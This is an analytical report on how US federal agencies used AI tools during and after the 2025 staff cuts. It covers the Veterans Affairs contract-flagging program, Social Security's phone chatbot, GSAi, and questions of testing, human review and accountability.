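Agencies used several AI tools during and after the cuts, with very uneven results. The 2025 tools ran on models that now look weak, but many of their worst mistakes came from poor instructions, missing information or haste. A stronger model would only partly fix those problems.

### The Veterans Affairs contract reviewer

The best-documented tool is a program Sahil Lavingia wrote at Veterans Affairs to identify contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the flagged contracts in 2025 and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all thought the program was flawed.

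Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and Veterans Affairs had about 76,000. Lavingia, who had no experience in health care or government, finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. He used older OpenAI models because the department already had a contract for them.

The program ran each contract through a model twice, giving it only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, each time. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second classified whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could drop. The main instruction was to mark anything not "directly supporting patient care" as munchable. Other instructions covered diversity programmes, "soft services" and work that employees could easily do themselves, mostly without defining those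 terms.

In the first pass, the model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A public database already held the correct values, so the program did not need a model to find them.

The second pass flagged more than 2,000 contracts. One provided internet service, which the model labeled "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". Another paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had found no information in that case, so it treated the work as administrative and flagged the contract.

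ProPublica found the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not prove the program caused the cancellations. The department said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed every decision, and it called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Employees described a hastier process. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters.

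Lavingia admitted that the program made mistakes and partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said that staff had fixed the incorrect values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

A current model could read every contract in full and would rarely get the value wrong. But a model that faithfully followed the same instruction would still flag the internet service, because it does not directly support patient care. A very good model might object to the instruction, but that would help only if somebody listened. The program also flagged over 500 contracts on the grounds that employees could do the work. ProPublica reported in a separate analysis of the instructions that Lavingia knew the department had a hiring freeze and could not take on people to do it, which no model could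 have learned from the contracts.

### Social Security's phone chatbot

The Social Security Administration developed and tested a phone chatbot under Biden but did not release it. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that her team first wanted to clean up the policy data the bot relied on, so that its answers would be accurate and consistent. The Trump administration launched a bot in 2025. She summed up the administration's attitude as "let's go fast and fix it later".

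One early caller was John McGing, a former Social Security employee. He wanted to know how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later claim back. The bot kept giving stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person.

Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, says automation gives people faster service and eases pressure on local offices. The agency's figures partly support him. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) confirmed in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* that the published phone statistics were accurate and that service had improved. The agency served 68 million callers in fiscal year 2025, up 65 percent, and the average time to answer fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. A press release followed, titled *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements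 at Social Security* (2025).

The chatbot accounts for only part of the improvement. It answers 74 frequently asked questions, a much simpler task than casework. The biggest monthly improvement late in the year, when the average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, came when the agency began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to the phones. The auditors did not examine what happened to those employees' usual work. The average also counts people who accept a callback as having waited zero minutes, though in September they waited about an hour. In about 25 million calls that year, the caller got no service.

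Automation, including older menu systems, handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, or about 35 million a year. That was roughly half of everyone the agency counted as served. In a post-call survey, 87 percent of respondents said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact. But the agency did not offer the survey to callers who had dealt only with automation, so the figure does not show how well automation worked for them.

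The average time to answer calls fell further in 2026, to 5.6 minutes from 28 in 2024, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), which relays the agency's announcement. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement under the current leadership, because the auditors' figures show the wait had already dropped to 12 minutes by September 2024, a month after a new phone system arrived.

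The backlog of initial disability claims, which require casework, fell from nearly 1.2 million to 911,000. The announcement credits a "digital-first strategy" and does not separate the effect of AI from other changes. Even so, an agency that had lost thousands of employees was processing claims faster, and critics who expected service to keep getting worse should take that into account.

### GSAi

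The GSA's chatbot, GSAi, was a more modest tool. The agency piloted it with 150 employees and had given about 1,500 access by March 2025. One of them called it "about as good as an intern" and said it gave "generic and guessable answers", according to WIRED reporting cited in Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*.

The tool ran on models that newer ones have long since surpassed, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5. But an internal memo also told employees not to enter nonpublic information, including emails and unfinished work, and any model will give generic answers without the relevant documents.

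Newer chatbots seem more useful. A State Department official quoted by Will estimated in October 2026 that the department's StateChat saves people about two hours a week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. That would be worthwhile across a large department, but it is far from replacing most of anyone's job.

### Why exam scores do not measure a job

DOGE's leaders sometimes presented AI as a full replacement for workers. Such claims often rely on models doing well on tests like the bar exam. Green (2025) objects in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. An exam predicts how well a person will do the job because people who can pass it tend to have other abilities that it does not test. A model may pass without those abilities. Exam questions also usually supply the relevant facts, while a claims examiner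 may spend much of the day working out what is missing from a file.

An earlier experiment by Green and his colleagues suggests that the people who build such tools may be poor judges of them. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 small teams to turn a few lines of US bankruptcy law into a website that would tell people how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not normally cancel, including child support, debts from fraud, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". A correct tool has to consider each debt separately.

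Thirteen of the 15 tools got this wrong. Several teams thought the law let fraudsters escape their debts by enrolling in school, and built that into their tools. Other tools ended the questions once a user reported owing child support, so they never covered the student loans. Adding a law student barely helped. Five of the six mixed teams produced faulty tools, as did eight of the nine others. Many of the law students also replaced the courts' idea of a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, which is easier to program but harsher on debtors.

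Escher and colleagues then asked whether participants would let court clerks without legal training record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, but none of the six law students did. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners both said no.

The study was small, and its inexperienced participants wrote the software by hand in a few hours in 2021. The results are weak evidence of how well a current AI model would handle the same law, and a good one would probably treat the debts as separate. The participants' misplaced confidence is more relevant to DOGE, whose engineers also worked quickly on subjects they did not know.

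*DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government* (Green, 2025) describes an earlier case in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency adopted a system called MiDAS to catch fraud and eliminate a third of its staff. MiDAS multiplied suspected fraud cases by five, and 93 percent of the accusations were false. The people it wrongly accused needed years of litigation to get their money back.

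### What stronger models change

Since then, AI has improved on tests that look much more like work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The same month, METR, an independent evaluator, found that public models can succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The equivalent figure was about an hour in March 2025, when GSAi reached 1,500 employees.

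Green's claim in June 2025 that AI could not cope with the demands of real software engineering now looks wrong. So does any argument that software lacks the ability to do skilled office work, although Moynihan relied on that argument less than many critics did. Stronger models also weaken the part of his case about institutional knowledge that concerns manuals and past decisions, because a model can read these in an afternoon.

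The models still have no access to information that nobody wrote down. A freelance project comes with a brief from a client who knows what they want, and METR's hardest tasks have answers that someone can check. Many disability claims have neither a clear brief nor a checkable answer. In March 2025, a senior Veterans Affairs official told DOGE in an email that the average claim took 130 days and that a pilot had processed 3 percent of recent claims in under 30 days. The official hoped to raise that share to 30 percent and eventually process all but the most complex claims within a few days. The pilot presumably handled the simplest claims, so its success is weak evidence about the rest.

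Moynihan's call for testing also still applies to stronger models. Veterans Affairs receives over 2 million disability claims a year, so a program that decided 99 percent of them correctly would still get over 20,000 wrong. Staff might get more wrong than that, because human error rates can be surprisingly high. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases that a state court had already decided in the creditor's favour. In 32 percent, the court should have made the creditor correct the paperwork first. The researchers designed an AI tool in response that points court staff to likely errors. To learn whether its software is more accurate than its employees, an agency has to measure both, and it needs experienced people to judge which decisions were right.

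Federal agencies have published little evidence that they do this. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times the total for 2023. Where agencies gave details, nearly 60 percent of uses were pilots or had not started. Agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the main basis for an important decision. Agencies left out some of the required information about testing, monitoring, appeals and other safeguards for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation.

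Some of those agencies may have done the tests without reporting them, but the public cannot tell. Agencies also interpret the risk categories differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated its AI uses as lower-risk whenever the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked similar uses as high-impact.

Better models do not make an agency obey the Privacy Act, which was the other half of Moynihan's complaint about DOGE. A model also cannot take responsibility for a wrong decision, a point Monge stressed more than Moynihan did. The people MiDAS falsely accused needed an official or a court with the power to reverse the accusations.

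### Who checks the output

The usual safeguard is to have a person review what the AI produces. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, called this "untenable" after the staff cuts. At the October 2026 conference Will covered, he said he would let AI agents run unsupervised only with "minimal privileges", good risk management and continuous monitoring. Rojas is an IT manager and security lead and seems to have had computer networks in mind, so his remarks do not show that the department has stopped checking decisions about people's benefits. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed at the same event. He compared unsupervised AI to a gun in a child's hands and said that whoever hands it over is "still responsible for the consequences".

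A Harvard law journal essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Rojas's. It argues that agencies should treat a model like a junior employee whose work always needs review. It also argues that the number of people available to review that work should limit how much AI an agency uses, which implies that an agency that has lost its reviewers should use less.

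The essay also advises against using a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but not whether it fits every relevant precedent. Summarising public comments, Kupor's favourite example, is hard to check because the obvious way to find out whether a summary missed something important is to read all 40,000 comments. The essay suggests testing the model on past rules, where staff have already read the comments. If a summary omits a significant objection and the agency fails to answer it, a court may strike down the rule. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to defend.

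Even with enough reviewers, review may be poor. Green points out that people are bad at telling good AI advice from bad, and that explanations tend to make them trust the advice more, even when it is wrong. The problem could get worse as models improve, because a reviewer who has approved 500 correct decisions in a row may check the next one less carefully.

### A check on executives

Schneier and Sanders think DOGE was more to blame than AI for the failures of 2025. Their essay *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* argues that a different administration could have used the same technology to translate government services, or to do a first review of the documents in disability claims, where they say 30,000 people a year die waiting for a decision. They would require agencies to disclose how they use AI, as Canada does, and want independent inspectors to enforce legally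 binding ethical rules. The fall in Social Security's disability backlog gives their optimism some support, though nobody has shown how much of the fall was due to AI.

Schneier and Sanders's warning about replacing staff applies even if AI does the job well. Their February 2025 essay describes the civil service as "ballast". A president can issue any order, but it has little effect until many employees change what they do, and those employees use their own judgement and usually outlast the president. If AI agents did the work, a leader could redirect a welfare programme or an immigration agency "with a single prompt change". More capable agents would let a leader control more of the government this way.

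They concede that an elected leader might use this power to carry out what voters asked for. Career staff also slow good reforms, as Dickerson's complaint suggests. But employees can refuse an unlawful order or resign over it, as the senior IRS official did over immigrants' tax data. A leader who wants to replace thousands of them also has to do it in public.

The Veterans Affairs program is a small example of how easily instructions can change. Part of its prompt pushed the model to flag more contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had probably added it after someone at DOGE complained that the program was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that every clarification he made in response to past errors dealt with contracts the program had failed to flag, rather than ones it had flagged by mistake.
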